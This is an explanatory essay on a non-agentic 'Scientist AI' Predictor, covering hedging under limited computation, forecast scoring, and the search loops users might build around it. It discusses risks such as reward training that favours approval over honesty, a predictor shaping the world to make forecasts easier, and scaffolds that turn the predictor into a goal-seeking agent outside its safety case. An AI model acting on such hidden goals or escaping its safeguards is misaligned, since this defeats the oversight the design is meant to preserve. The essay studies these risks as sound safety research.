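# Search loops built around a hedging predictor: does the system stay non-agentic?

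## A predictor that hedges, and why its users may put it in a loop

Scientist AI is an AI system designed to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is developing it under the scientific direction of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the proposal at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They were worried that leading AI companies were trying to build general-purpose agents, systems that plan and act on their own across almost everything people can do. They argued that nobody yet knows how to set such an agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour, and that a system that only explains and predicts could deliver many of the same benefits. They wanted Scientist AI to serve as a research tool for scientists, a guardrail that checks the actions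 other AI systems propose, and an aid in designing more advanced AI safely.

In the summer of 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argued formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, is very unlikely to come out of training with harmful aims. Their argument covers only the Predictor and leaves the systems people may build on top of it to future work. We can expect such systems because a Predictor that reports only probabilities will often report middling ones, and a user who needs a more definite answer can write a program that calls it thousands of times, compares the answers and acts on the best. It is an open question how much of the Predictor's safety carries over to that program.

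### What the Predictor computes

A user gives the Predictor a context *x* and a statement *y*, and it returns *Q*(*y*|*x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. The statement has to assert something that is either true or false, even if nobody knows which yet, as with "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" doesn't qualify because it asserts nothing.

The estimate aims at a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior belief on evidence. The prior, *P*₀, spreads belief over causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others. Shorter models get more weight: in the 2025 proposal, ten extra bits of description cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The evidence is a fixed dataset *D*ₙ of *n* records. Updating on it raises the weight of theories that made those records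 likely and lowers the weight of the others, which gives

*P*ₙ(*y*|*x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

This is in effect an average over all the theories not yet ruled out, each weighted by its credibility. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and a drug has a 0.9 chance of working under one and a 0.2 chance under the other. The posterior probability that the drug works is then 0.55. A system that picked one theory and ignored the other would report 0.9 or 0.2 without a reason to prefer either theory.

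Nobody can compute this average exactly for any interesting question. Even finding the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires summing over every other cause of wet grass (sprinklers, sleet, snow) and everything else the question leaves unstated. LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate the average, using a loss that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. The network can answer immediately or average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes.

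Most human text consists of claims, and many of them are false, so before training the designers rewrite each claim as a record that somebody made it. A page from the Flat Earth Society becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that ...", which is true. The Predictor still has to infer the probability that the Earth is flat from everything else in the dataset. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs go in as facts.

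### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

Today's chatbots learn first by imitating human text, then by being rewarded for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues say both stages cause implicit agency, their term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Human text reflects human drives, and the rewards favour whatever answers win approval, honest or not.

The proposed remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the training process may reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the best one, but this rule bars them from choosing a version by how accurate its forecasts proved after release. A Predictor can improve that accuracy by making the world easier to forecast, so selecting on it would favour versions that do. Developers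 may include events after release as ordinary records in the dataset for a new training run, but they may not feed them back into the current run.

The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. It can estimate how a market would move if a particular price forecast became public, or what a con man would do next. These estimates require a model of agents, but the designers claim that such a model need not itself be an agent. As a second precaution, the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it would have nowhere to store progress on a long-running scheme.

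*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes this detachment in a scientific setting. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages across them and has no drive to find the experiment that would decide between them. This is attractive for safety, but a laboratory that has to choose between the theories by a deadline will probably see it as a shortcoming and look for a way around it.

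### Where the middling answers come from

A predictor can give a probability near 0.5 for two different reasons. In the drug example, the records don't contain enough information to settle the question. The posterior itself is 0.55, and more computation on the same records won't change it. In other cases the data fully determine the answer, but the predictor doesn't have enough computation to work it out.

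A Predictor might be asked whether the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number *N* ends in 1 or 3, where *N* is the product of two large primes that a stranger chose at random and kept secret. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the answer is yes for about half of all such numbers. For this particular *N*, arithmetic alone fixes the answer, so the posterior is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Finding out which requires factoring *N*, and no publicly known method lets ordinary computers factor a well-chosen number of that size in a practical amount of time. A Predictor that cannot factor *N* can use only the base rate, so it returns 0.5. Hedging here means giving a middling probability in place of a computation that nobody ran.

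Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow for a Predictor that fails to recognise deducible statements. They call a statement deducible from some evidence when the prior, updated on that evidence, gives it probability 0 or 1, and they note that establishing this can take a lot of computation. In the 2025 proposal, they call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty", to distinguish it from uncertainty that more data would remove.

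It is easy to see why training should produce hedging here and not guessing. Imagine many such numbers in the training set, half with posterior 1 and half with posterior 0, and a network that cannot tell the halves apart. It has to give all of them the same answer *q*. If the loss is the squared distance from the posterior, the average loss is

½(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*² = ¼ + (*q* − ½)².

The loss is lowest at *q* = ½, where it is 0.25. Predicting 0.99 for every number gives a loss of 0.49, almost twice as much. The 2026 paper does not specify squared error, but the minimum is in the same place for any loss under which honest probabilities score best.

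The formal property that the paper does require, epistemic caution, restricts unjustified confidence but allows any amount of unjustified doubt. For a tolerance ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if it reports more than 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or less than ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, for example, it fails if it reports more than 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.90, or less than 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.10. A family of Predictors is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failing queries shrinks to zero as training continues. An answer of 0.5 never counts as a failure, even where the posterior is 1.

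A machine that returns 0.5 to every question is perfectly cautious, but nobody would want it. It is also consequence-invariant, since the paper notes that constant predictors satisfy that condition. The training loss rules it out because the loss is positive for any Predictor that departs from the posterior, so the pressure toward sharper answers has to come from accuracy and from the computation available to achieve it. The paper's accuracy claims apply as data and computation grow without limit. They do not determine how often a real Predictor with a finite budget will hedge, or on which questions. Such a Predictor may also fail to hedge when it should, and the authors expect some overconfident answers to remain, on queries that become rarer as training proceeds.

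### Honest forecasts can still be useless

Forecasters have long had a way to separate trustworthiness from usefulness. The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Sort *N* forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ forecasts of probability *f*ₖ, let *o*ₖ be the fraction of them that came true, and let *o* be the fraction of all *N* statements that came true. Then

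Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration. It is zero when exactly 70% of the statements given 70% are true, and likewise for every other stated probability. The second term, resolution, measures how far the share of true statements in each group given the same probability differs from the overall base rate, and so how well the forecasts separate true statements from false ones. It is subtracted because higher resolution lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it.

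When half the statements in a set are true, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table compares three forecasters. The second and third each put half the statements in a high group and half in a low group.

| Forecasts | Fraction true in each group | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.04 | 0.294 |

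The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, so a check on calibration alone could not tell them apart. They differ only in resolution, which is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 for the second and zero for the first, who always answers 0.5. The third can separate true from false to some degree but exaggerates, and scores worse than the first. Hedging is useful in a safety design because false confidence can do more harm than a lack of information.

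Low resolution becomes a problem when someone has to choose. A chemist has a thousand candidate compounds, half of which work, and money to test ten. If the Predictor returns 0.5 for every compound, it gives the chemist no help in choosing, and on average five of the ten tested will work. If it returns calibrated predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the chemist can pick ten from the higher group and expect nine to work.

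Calibration is also a property of a collection of forecasts, whereas the posterior is the target for each individual statement. The hedged answers about prime factors are perfectly calibrated as a collection, because half of the statements are true. But each answer is 0.5 away from its own posterior, the largest error an answer of 0.5 can have. A user could reduce that error by using more computation on the question.

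### The argument that users will build loops

A loop here is a procedure that calls the Predictor, uses the answer to choose its next call or action, and repeats. A scaffold is the code that runs the loop, stores its results and connects it to tools. It includes a selection rule, which ranks the options and picks one. For example, a factory manager might have a language model draft a thousand plans for raising output, ask the Predictor for the probability that each would raise it by 5%, keep the twenty best, have the language model vary those, and repeat the process. Every answer from the Predictor is an honest estimate, and the push toward higher output comes entirely from the scaffold.

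None of the LawZero documents sets out the following argument whole. It is a reconstruction, and its support is uneven from step to step.

1. A Predictor with limited computation hedges on hard questions. Both papers by Bengio and his co-authors state this themselves. The 2026 paper traces it to insufficient computation, and the 2025 proposal adds that further computation can reduce it.

2. Users need sharper answers than that. No source argues the point directly. It follows from the jobs the designers have in mind, such as speeding up research, together with the advice of Bengio and colleagues that a system should abstain in safety-critical settings when its uncertainty is large. Each abstention leaves the user without an answer.

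3. Repeated calls and a selection rule can supply some of the missing sharpness. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed extra computation at the time of the question, in which the system generates explanations and proofs to refine its first estimate, and they likened this to the search over future moves in the Go program AlphaGo. They also described a research cycle in which a learned generator proposes experiments likely to discriminate between theories, people run them, and the results enter the next round of inference.

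4. Usefulness and competition push people to build such loops. This appears in the 2026 paper as an objection that the authors set themselves: competitive systems would have to run experiments, gather information and adapt as they go, and a system that cannot do so would lose out to those that can. The 2025 proposal describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by asking it over and over what an agent would do to reach some goal and having outside code carry out the answers.

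5. A loop that selects for outcomes is an optimiser, a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest, and the Predictor's safety case does not cover it. The 2026 paper puts agentic scaffolds outside its scope and remarks that a system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had already warned that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, because drawing high-probability plans might mimic the maximisation of a reward.

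The first step and the last clause of the final step are the best supported, because the designers concede both. A loop outside the proof may still be harmless, though, since "not covered" means only that nobody has yet made the case that it is. The third step holds only for some questions. More computation can move the predictor's answer about prime factors to 0 or 1, but its answer about the drug will stay at 0.55 until somebody collects new data.

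The second and fourth steps are predictions about people, and LawZero's documents contain no data on how users behave. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety paper, describes agentic extensions of the Predictor as part of its current research. If the people most committed to a non-agentic Predictor are working on agentic systems around it, it seems reasonable to expect that customers will want them too.

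Restrictions on access might weaken the fourth step. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could accept only factual queries and refuse questions about how agents behave, with another instance of the system screening out requests likely to cause serious harm. Refusing questions about agents would stop the loop from the 2025 warning, which depends on asking what an agent would do. It would do little against the factory manager's loop, because the plans there come from elsewhere and the Predictor is asked only a factual question about whether output would rise if the factory followed a given plan.

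Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about competition by leaving the Predictor unchanged and placing any agency a system needs in the loop around it, through a scaffold or a human process that works under explicit, audited criteria. They consider a goal written in readable code safer than one that training has hidden in a network's weights.

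## When repeated questions sharpen a hedged answer and when they cannot

In the mildest loops around the Predictor, the scaffold only sends it more questions and combines the answers. The scaffold runs no experiments and looks nothing up, so no new data enters the loop. Such a loop cannot help with the drug question, which needs more data, but it may help with questions like the one about the prime factor, which need more computation.

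### Asking the same question again

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe keeps no memory between queries. If the network also computes its answer without random sampling, repeating a question word for word returns the same number every time. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a user can collect many and take the most common.

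A user of the Predictor can create some variety by rewording the question. Suppose that all wordings share an error *b*, and that each wording adds an error of its own, which averages out to zero across wordings and has standard deviation *s*. The average of *m* wordings then has a typical (root-mean-square) error of

√(*b*² + *s*²/*m*).

With *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, the typical error is 0.224 for a single wording and 0.200 for the average of a hundred wordings. Adding more wordings cannot bring it below 0.2. On the prime-factor question, the Predictor returns 0.5 however the user phrases it, so every wording has the same error and averaging removes none of it.

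Averaging repeated answers helps even less when the Predictor is better trained. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether a Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of the same statement. A Predictor that passes has little scatter left to average out, though it may still be consistently wrong.

### Splitting the question into parts

A more promising loop asks about intermediate statements first. The rules of probability allow anyone to break up a question this way:

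*Q*(*y*|*x*) = Σ_*z* *Q*(*z*|*x*) *Q*(*y*|*x*, *z*),

where *z* runs over every combination of truth values that the intermediate statements can take.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will carry a 40-tonne crane, and the Predictor returns 0.5. The scaffold then queries whether the girders are made of the stronger of two steels, and gets 0.9. It repeats the crane query assuming each steel in turn, and gets 0.95 for the stronger and 0.10 for the weaker. The combined answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865.

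If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, the sum would equal the direct answer and splitting the question would gain nothing. Here the two differ, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. Splitting helps when the Predictor makes smaller errors on the parts than on the whole, which is often plausible but never guaranteed. The benefit also depends on which parts are chosen. If the scaffold had asked whether the bridge is green, the Predictor would have answered 0.5 to the crane question under both assumptions, and the sum would also have been 0.5.

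The computation required grows quickly with the number of statements. Ten yes/no statements have 1,024 combinations of truth values, and thirty have more than a billion. A practical loop has to sample a few combinations or arrange the statements so that each call needs only a short summary of the earlier ones.

### How much one call can compute

Splitting works partly because of how today's language models are built. Most are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs another's result has to wait for a later layer. One call can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, however long the question. When the scaffold writes an intermediate result into the context and calls again, the new call can start from that result. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers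 to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the network's depth bounds the number of serial computations when there are no intermediate steps, and *T* intermediate steps raise the possible number to *T*. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to work with the same architectures as standard language models, so it would have the same limit.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes which problems a transformer can solve with a chain of a given length as the length of the input, *n*, grows.

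| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count. Under standard conjectures, this excludes simulating every finite-state machine and deciding whether a path joins two points in a one-way network. |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n*. Under standard conjectures, the path problem stays out of reach. |
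| About *n* | Every finite-state machine, and at most the problems solvable with memory proportional to *n*. |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and, after each, moves between a fixed set of states, as a turnstile does between locked and unlocked. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the positive results by showing how a transformer can imitate a general-purpose computer, with one intermediate token (roughly a word) for each step. They assumed idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation. They found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help, and they doubted that a polynomial number of calls to a large model would be practical. Even a polynomial number might not be enough for the prime-factor question, because nobody knows a polynomial-time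 method for factoring on an ordinary computer.

These results describe what a transformer with well-chosen weights could do. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that applies to any transformer, however it was trained. A procedure that runs the network a constant number of times still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, so its accuracy can't exceed the best that such circuits achieve on the task, which the paper calls the task's ceiling. On tasks with a low ceiling, a scaffold that always makes five calls therefore eventually fails as the questions get longer. The number of sequential calls has to grow with the length of the question. Padding the context with filler or sending a thousand paraphrases at once doesn't help, because both add parallel work but no sequential steps.

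He and colleagues tested this on a task in which an object can sit in any of 60 orientations and the network has to work out its final orientation after a list of rotations. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Small four-layer transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those notes with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks that wrote no notes could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Writing down only some of the intermediate orientations left accuracy at chance.

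Large models also lost accuracy when the team erased their reasoning and forced them to answer immediately. Four openly available models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics contest. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliarity of answering immediately, since the models had learned to reason first. The experiment with small networks is cleaner because theory predicted the accuracy in advance.

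### A worked example with ten steps

Suppose a valve is closed at the start of the night. The control system follows ten operating rules, each of which switches the valve between open and closed if a certain condition holds. The Predictor has the night's full log in its context, and a user asks whether the valve is open in the morning. It is open if an odd number of the ten conditions held, so the answer depends on their parity.

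Parity is unforgiving. If a predictor judges step *i* correctly with probability *pᵢ*, and its errors are independent, then its final answer is correct with probability

½ [1 + (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1) ⋯ (2*p*₁₀ − 1)].

If the predictor works out nine conditions perfectly but has to guess the tenth, one factor is zero and the result is exactly 0.5. A single call without enough computation for all ten conditions should therefore hedge completely.

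Suppose the scaffold now makes ten calls, and in each one it gives the predictor the valve's current position and asks whether the next condition held. If each call is right 99% of the time, the final answer is right with probability ½(1 + 0.98¹⁰), or about 0.91. If each call is right 90% of the time, that probability falls to ½(1 + 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.55, and the ten calls have helped very little. Longer chains need more accurate calls. With a hundred rules and 99% accuracy per call, the final answer is right only 57% of the time, and getting back to 91% takes 99.9% accuracy per call.

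The independence assumption matters because a single misreading could flip several judgments at once. Flipping all ten would not change the answer, since an even number of flips cancels out, but flipping three would make it wrong every time.

Whether the final answer is calibrated depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold carries the probabilities through the chain, it reports 0.91 or 0.09 in the first case and 0.55 or 0.45 in the second, and these figures match how often it is right. A poorly designed scaffold might round each answer to yes or no and report the end result as certain. With 90% accuracy per call, that result would be right 55% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.45. The single hedged call scores 0.25, so this loop has made the forecast worse.

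The example shows the value of giving each condition its own call. Parity alone doesn't require a chain, because one call could count the ten yes/no answers if they were already in the context. In the experiments by He and colleagues, small networks without notes also did well on products that need only counting.

### More computation but no new facts

A result from information theory called the data-processing inequality sets the limit for every loop of this kind. Let *Y* be the truth of the statement, *X* the context given to the Predictor, and *Z* anything that the loop computes from *X*. Then

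*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. The Predictor's weights don't alter this, because training fixed them before the question came up. A posterior of 0.55 leaves 0.993 bits of uncertainty about whether the drug works, and no amount of thinking removes any of it. If a thinking loop moves that answer to 0.9, it has introduced an error, even if each step of its reasoning looks sensible.

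It may seem odd that the loop can help at all, given this inequality. The explanation is that mutual information ignores the cost of computation. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An opponent's intercepted messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans by the standard measure, but someone who cannot break the code can't use it. The researchers therefore defined information relative to a family *V* of predictors, such as all those that a network of a given size can represent:

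*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*).

Here *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve when given *X*, and *H*_V(*Y*) is the lowest that any can achieve without *X*. The surprise at an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. When the family includes every possible function, the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information.

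On the prime-factor question, the number *N* carries one bit about the answer by the standard measure, because *N* determines the answer. For predictors that can't factor *N*, it carries no usable information, since their best answer is 0.5 with or without it. If someone writes the smaller factor into the context, the usable information rises to one bit, because the predictor only has to read off the last digit. The standard measure stays at one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can raise usable information without violating the data-processing inequality, because it makes existing information easier to use without creating any. In the valve example, one call extracts none of the one bit in the log, and ten calls at 99% accuracy extract about 0.56 bits.

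An intermediate result can also make the final answer worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative when a model would have done better by ignoring its input. In a chain, a plausible but false intermediate statement can have this effect.

By the same reasoning, a scaffold that runs a program on the context adds only computation, but one that searches a database may add new facts, so the inequality no longer limits it to the information in the original context.

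### Proposing answers and checking them

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a proposed factor of *N* can be tested with one division. In such cases, a loop can use a second program to propose candidates and the Predictor, or ordinary code, to test each one. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the check never fails, the chance that at least one of sixty attempts succeeds is about 95%.

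Fornasiere and colleagues base Scientist AI's division of labour on this idea, with a generator that freely proposes hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator that judges them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier uses advice from a powerful, untrusted prover. They argue that the generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

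Easy checking isn't enough if the proposals are almost never right. There are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes with 300 digits, so a loop that guesses factors of a 600-digit *N* has practically no chance of finding one. If *N* had only 60 digits, the scaffold could run a standard factoring program, and the Predictor's 0.5 would quickly become 0 or 1.

Checking can also be as hard as solving. He and colleagues show that a checker that makes a single pass can grade a chain of reasoning only if each step follows by a shallow computation from the input and a limited number of earlier steps. In the rotation task, each new orientation follows from the last one and the next rotation, so the checker can verify all the steps at the same time. If a chain skips a long calculation, the checker would have to redo it. If the checker receives only a final conclusion, any shallow checker would also be a shallow solver.

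In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), independent researcher Johan Land measured how much proposing and judging can add in practice. His system attempts puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver gets two guesses at applying that rule to a new grid. The system collects up to 29 candidate answers from three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some prompts present the puzzle as text, others present it as a picture, and others ask for a program that solves it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates together, and each picks two answers.

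The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the system on puzzles that Land had not seen and announced the result on February 3, 2026.

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's search system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high setting | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

GPT-5.2 supplied 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, so its score is the fairest comparison. The loop scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about twenty times as much. Part of the gain comes from combining different models, and Land found that Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved several puzzles when working from text. Land expected the advantage to shrink as single models improve, and noted that newer releases had already narrowed the gap at far lower cost.

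In a separate run on 167 public test grids, taking the most common answers would have solved 120. The judges raised this to 127 by recognising correct answers that few candidates had given, and one judge solved one more grid by combining several wrong candidates. At least one candidate was correct on 144 grids, so perfect selection would have solved 17 more than the judges' selection did. These figures come from a single run on puzzles that Land had used while tuning the system, so the judges' gain of seven is only a rough estimate.

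Agreement among the candidates was a useful signal of which answers to trust. The system stopped early on 37 grids because its first eight candidates largely agreed, and it got 36 of those right. It got 71% of the other 130 right. But the share of candidates giving an answer is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. On one grid, twelve candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave a second wrong answer, and only one was correct. A scaffold that treated vote shares as probabilities would have given the correct answer about 3% and the most popular wrong one about 41%. The judges chose the correct answer on this grid, but on other grids they chose a wrong majority answer.

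The system got one early-stopped grid wrong, and all the models made the same assumption on it. The puzzle included a legend, and the examples left open whether its meaning stayed the same or was reversed in the test. This resembles the drug question more than the prime-factor question, because more thinking about the same examples won't decide between the two readings.

Land also found that more structure does not always help. Iterative refinement and prompts that prescribed how to reason made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. Simple attempts to break puzzles into stages also reduced variety. He et al. found that models depend heavily on intermediate steps. These findings are compatible because a single line of reasoning may need many steps in sequence, while a search needs separate lines that don't repeat one another's mistakes.

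Both studies measured how often language models answered correctly, and the models gave their answers without probabilities. The results are good evidence that loops can raise accuracy, but very little evidence about whether a loop around a calibrated Predictor would stay calibrated.

### The loop that Scientist AI already contains

LawZero's design includes its own thinking loop, in which the Explainer proposes intermediate statements and may arrange them in a chain or network that fixes the order of evaluation. The Predictor supplies their truth values and uses them to estimate the answer. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and return the average estimate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the neural network could reach in one step.

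This is the splitting formula with sampling in place of the full sum, so the answer can vary between runs, and asking again helps a little. For a fixed set of statements, the average of 100 independent samples has a standard error of at most 0.05. More samples bring the result closer to what the Predictor's probabilities imply, but they cannot correct those probabilities.

In the 2026 paper, *Q*(*y*|*x*) stands for the full prediction, whether it comes straight from the network or from averaging with the Explainer. The safety argument is therefore meant to cover a system that already calls itself repeatedly, so repetition alone doesn't put a loop outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues treat the Explainer as a way to save computation, not to determine what is true. If the Predictor were perfect, every choice of intermediate statements would lead to the same answer, so the Explainer could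 not influence the result. If the Predictor is imperfect, the Explainer can influence the result by proposing statements that the Predictor gets wrong.

They also see the Explainer as a safeguard. To return a false all-clear about a danger, the system would have to go through a chain of explicit statements, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. The result from He and colleagues suggests that this works well only if each step is small enough for the Predictor to check in one call. If a chain leaves out a long calculation between two statements, the Predictor may miss an error there.

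In loops that users build, it matters how the scaffold chooses its questions and what it does with the answers. The Explainer looks for statements that help explain the query, and the system averages the results. A user's scaffold could make the same calls, but try forty sets of statements and keep only the highest probability. It would then be searching for the answer the user wants instead of estimating a probability, and the Predictor's errors would affect which answer it kept.

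## Loops that choose the next experiment

Thinking alone leaves the prediction for the drug question at 0.55, because the records don't show which of the two theories is right, but an experiment can. Suppose one theory puts the chance that the drug works in any one patient at 0.9, the other puts it at 0.2, and a doctor tries the drug on one person. If it works, the weight of the 0.9 theory rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the predicted chance for the next patient rises to 0.77. If it fails, that chance drops to 0.28.

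Experiments cost money and many would reveal little, so the scaffold needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that experimenters should judge an experiment by how much information they expect it to provide.

### Expected information gain

Let θ stand for whatever the experimenter wants to find out, such as which theory is true. Its entropy,

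*H*(θ) = −Σ *p*(θ) log₂ *p*(θ),

measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis has probability 1, and log₂ *n* when *n* hypotheses are equally likely. If an experiment with design *d* can have various outcomes *y*, its expected information gain is

EIG(*d*) = *H*(θ) − E_*y*[*H*(θ|*y*, *d*)].

This is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty that will remain on average once the outcome is in, where E_*y* weights each outcome by its predicted probability. The same quantity has a second form:

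EIG(*d*) = *H*(*y*|*d*) − E_θ[*H*(*y*|θ, *d*)].

The first term is the current uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew θ. Trying the drug on one patient is expected to remove about 0.4 bits of the 1-bit uncertainty about the two theories.

The second form suits a Predictor because it needs only the probabilities of outcomes. A scaffold could run the whole procedure like this:

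1. List the hypotheses and ask the Predictor how probable each one is.
2. List some possible experiments. For each experiment and each hypothesis, ask how probable each outcome would be if that hypothesis were true.
3. Calculate the expected information gain of every experiment.
4. Have a laboratory run the experiment with the highest value.
5. Multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

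The Predictor answers questions in the first two steps, and ordinary code chooses the next experiment. Something else, perhaps a language model or a person, has to supply the hypotheses and the experiments. In step 5, the scaffold could instead add the result to the context and query the Predictor about every hypothesis again. A perfect Predictor would give the same numbers either way, so a difference is a sign of error.

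There are often too many possible experiments to list. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues included a learned generator in their research cycle, which would propose more informative experiments more often. To train it efficiently, they would create synthetic examples by drawing a candidate experiment, then a theory from the posterior, then an outcome that the theory makes likely. Another network would learn from these examples to estimate information gain, and its estimates would guide the generator. They presented this as a way to design experiments without using agents that learn from rewards.

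### One active compound among 64

A laboratory has 64 compounds. Exactly one is active, and each is equally likely to be it, so the uncertainty is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The laboratory can pool any number of compounds in a single test, which is positive if the pool contains the active one.

| Compounds in the pool | Chance of a positive result, error-free test | EIG, error-free test | EIG, 10% of results wrong |
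|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 32 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 16 | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.12 bits | 0.04 bits |

If tests are error-free, the loop tests 32 of the 64 compounds together, then half of the 32 that could still include the active one, and so on, and finds it in six tests. Testing compounds one at a time takes about 32 tests on average.

If 10% of results are wrong, even someone who knew the active compound would be unsure of the outcome. That uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so a test that splits the compounds in half yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Removing six bits of uncertainty then takes at least 6/0.53, or about 11, tests on average. A positive result no longer rules out any compound, but it raises the probability that each compound in the pool is the active one from 1/64, about 1.6%, to 2.8%, and lowers it to 0.3% for each of the others.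 The next pool should therefore hold half of the remaining probability, for instance 16 compounds from each group.

Scoring a hundred candidate pools against 64 hypotheses takes 6,400 calls to the Predictor per round. This is a lot of computation to avoid one laboratory test, but it may be worthwhile when a test takes weeks.

### What a loop misses by looking one step ahead

The loop is greedy. It picks the best next experiment without accounting for what later ones could add. In *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011), Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause identified a form of diminishing returns that limits the resulting loss, in which an experiment's expected benefit never grows as other results come in. If no experiment has a negative expected benefit either, a greedy strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best strategy with the same number of experiments.

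Ruling out hypotheses with error-free tests meets this condition. When such tests have yes/no results, the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly also has the highest information gain, so the two rules agree. If all hypotheses start out equally likely, the greedy loop needs on average at most a certain multiple of the tests the best strategy needs, and that multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For the 64 compounds, the greedy loop needs no more tests than the best strategy.

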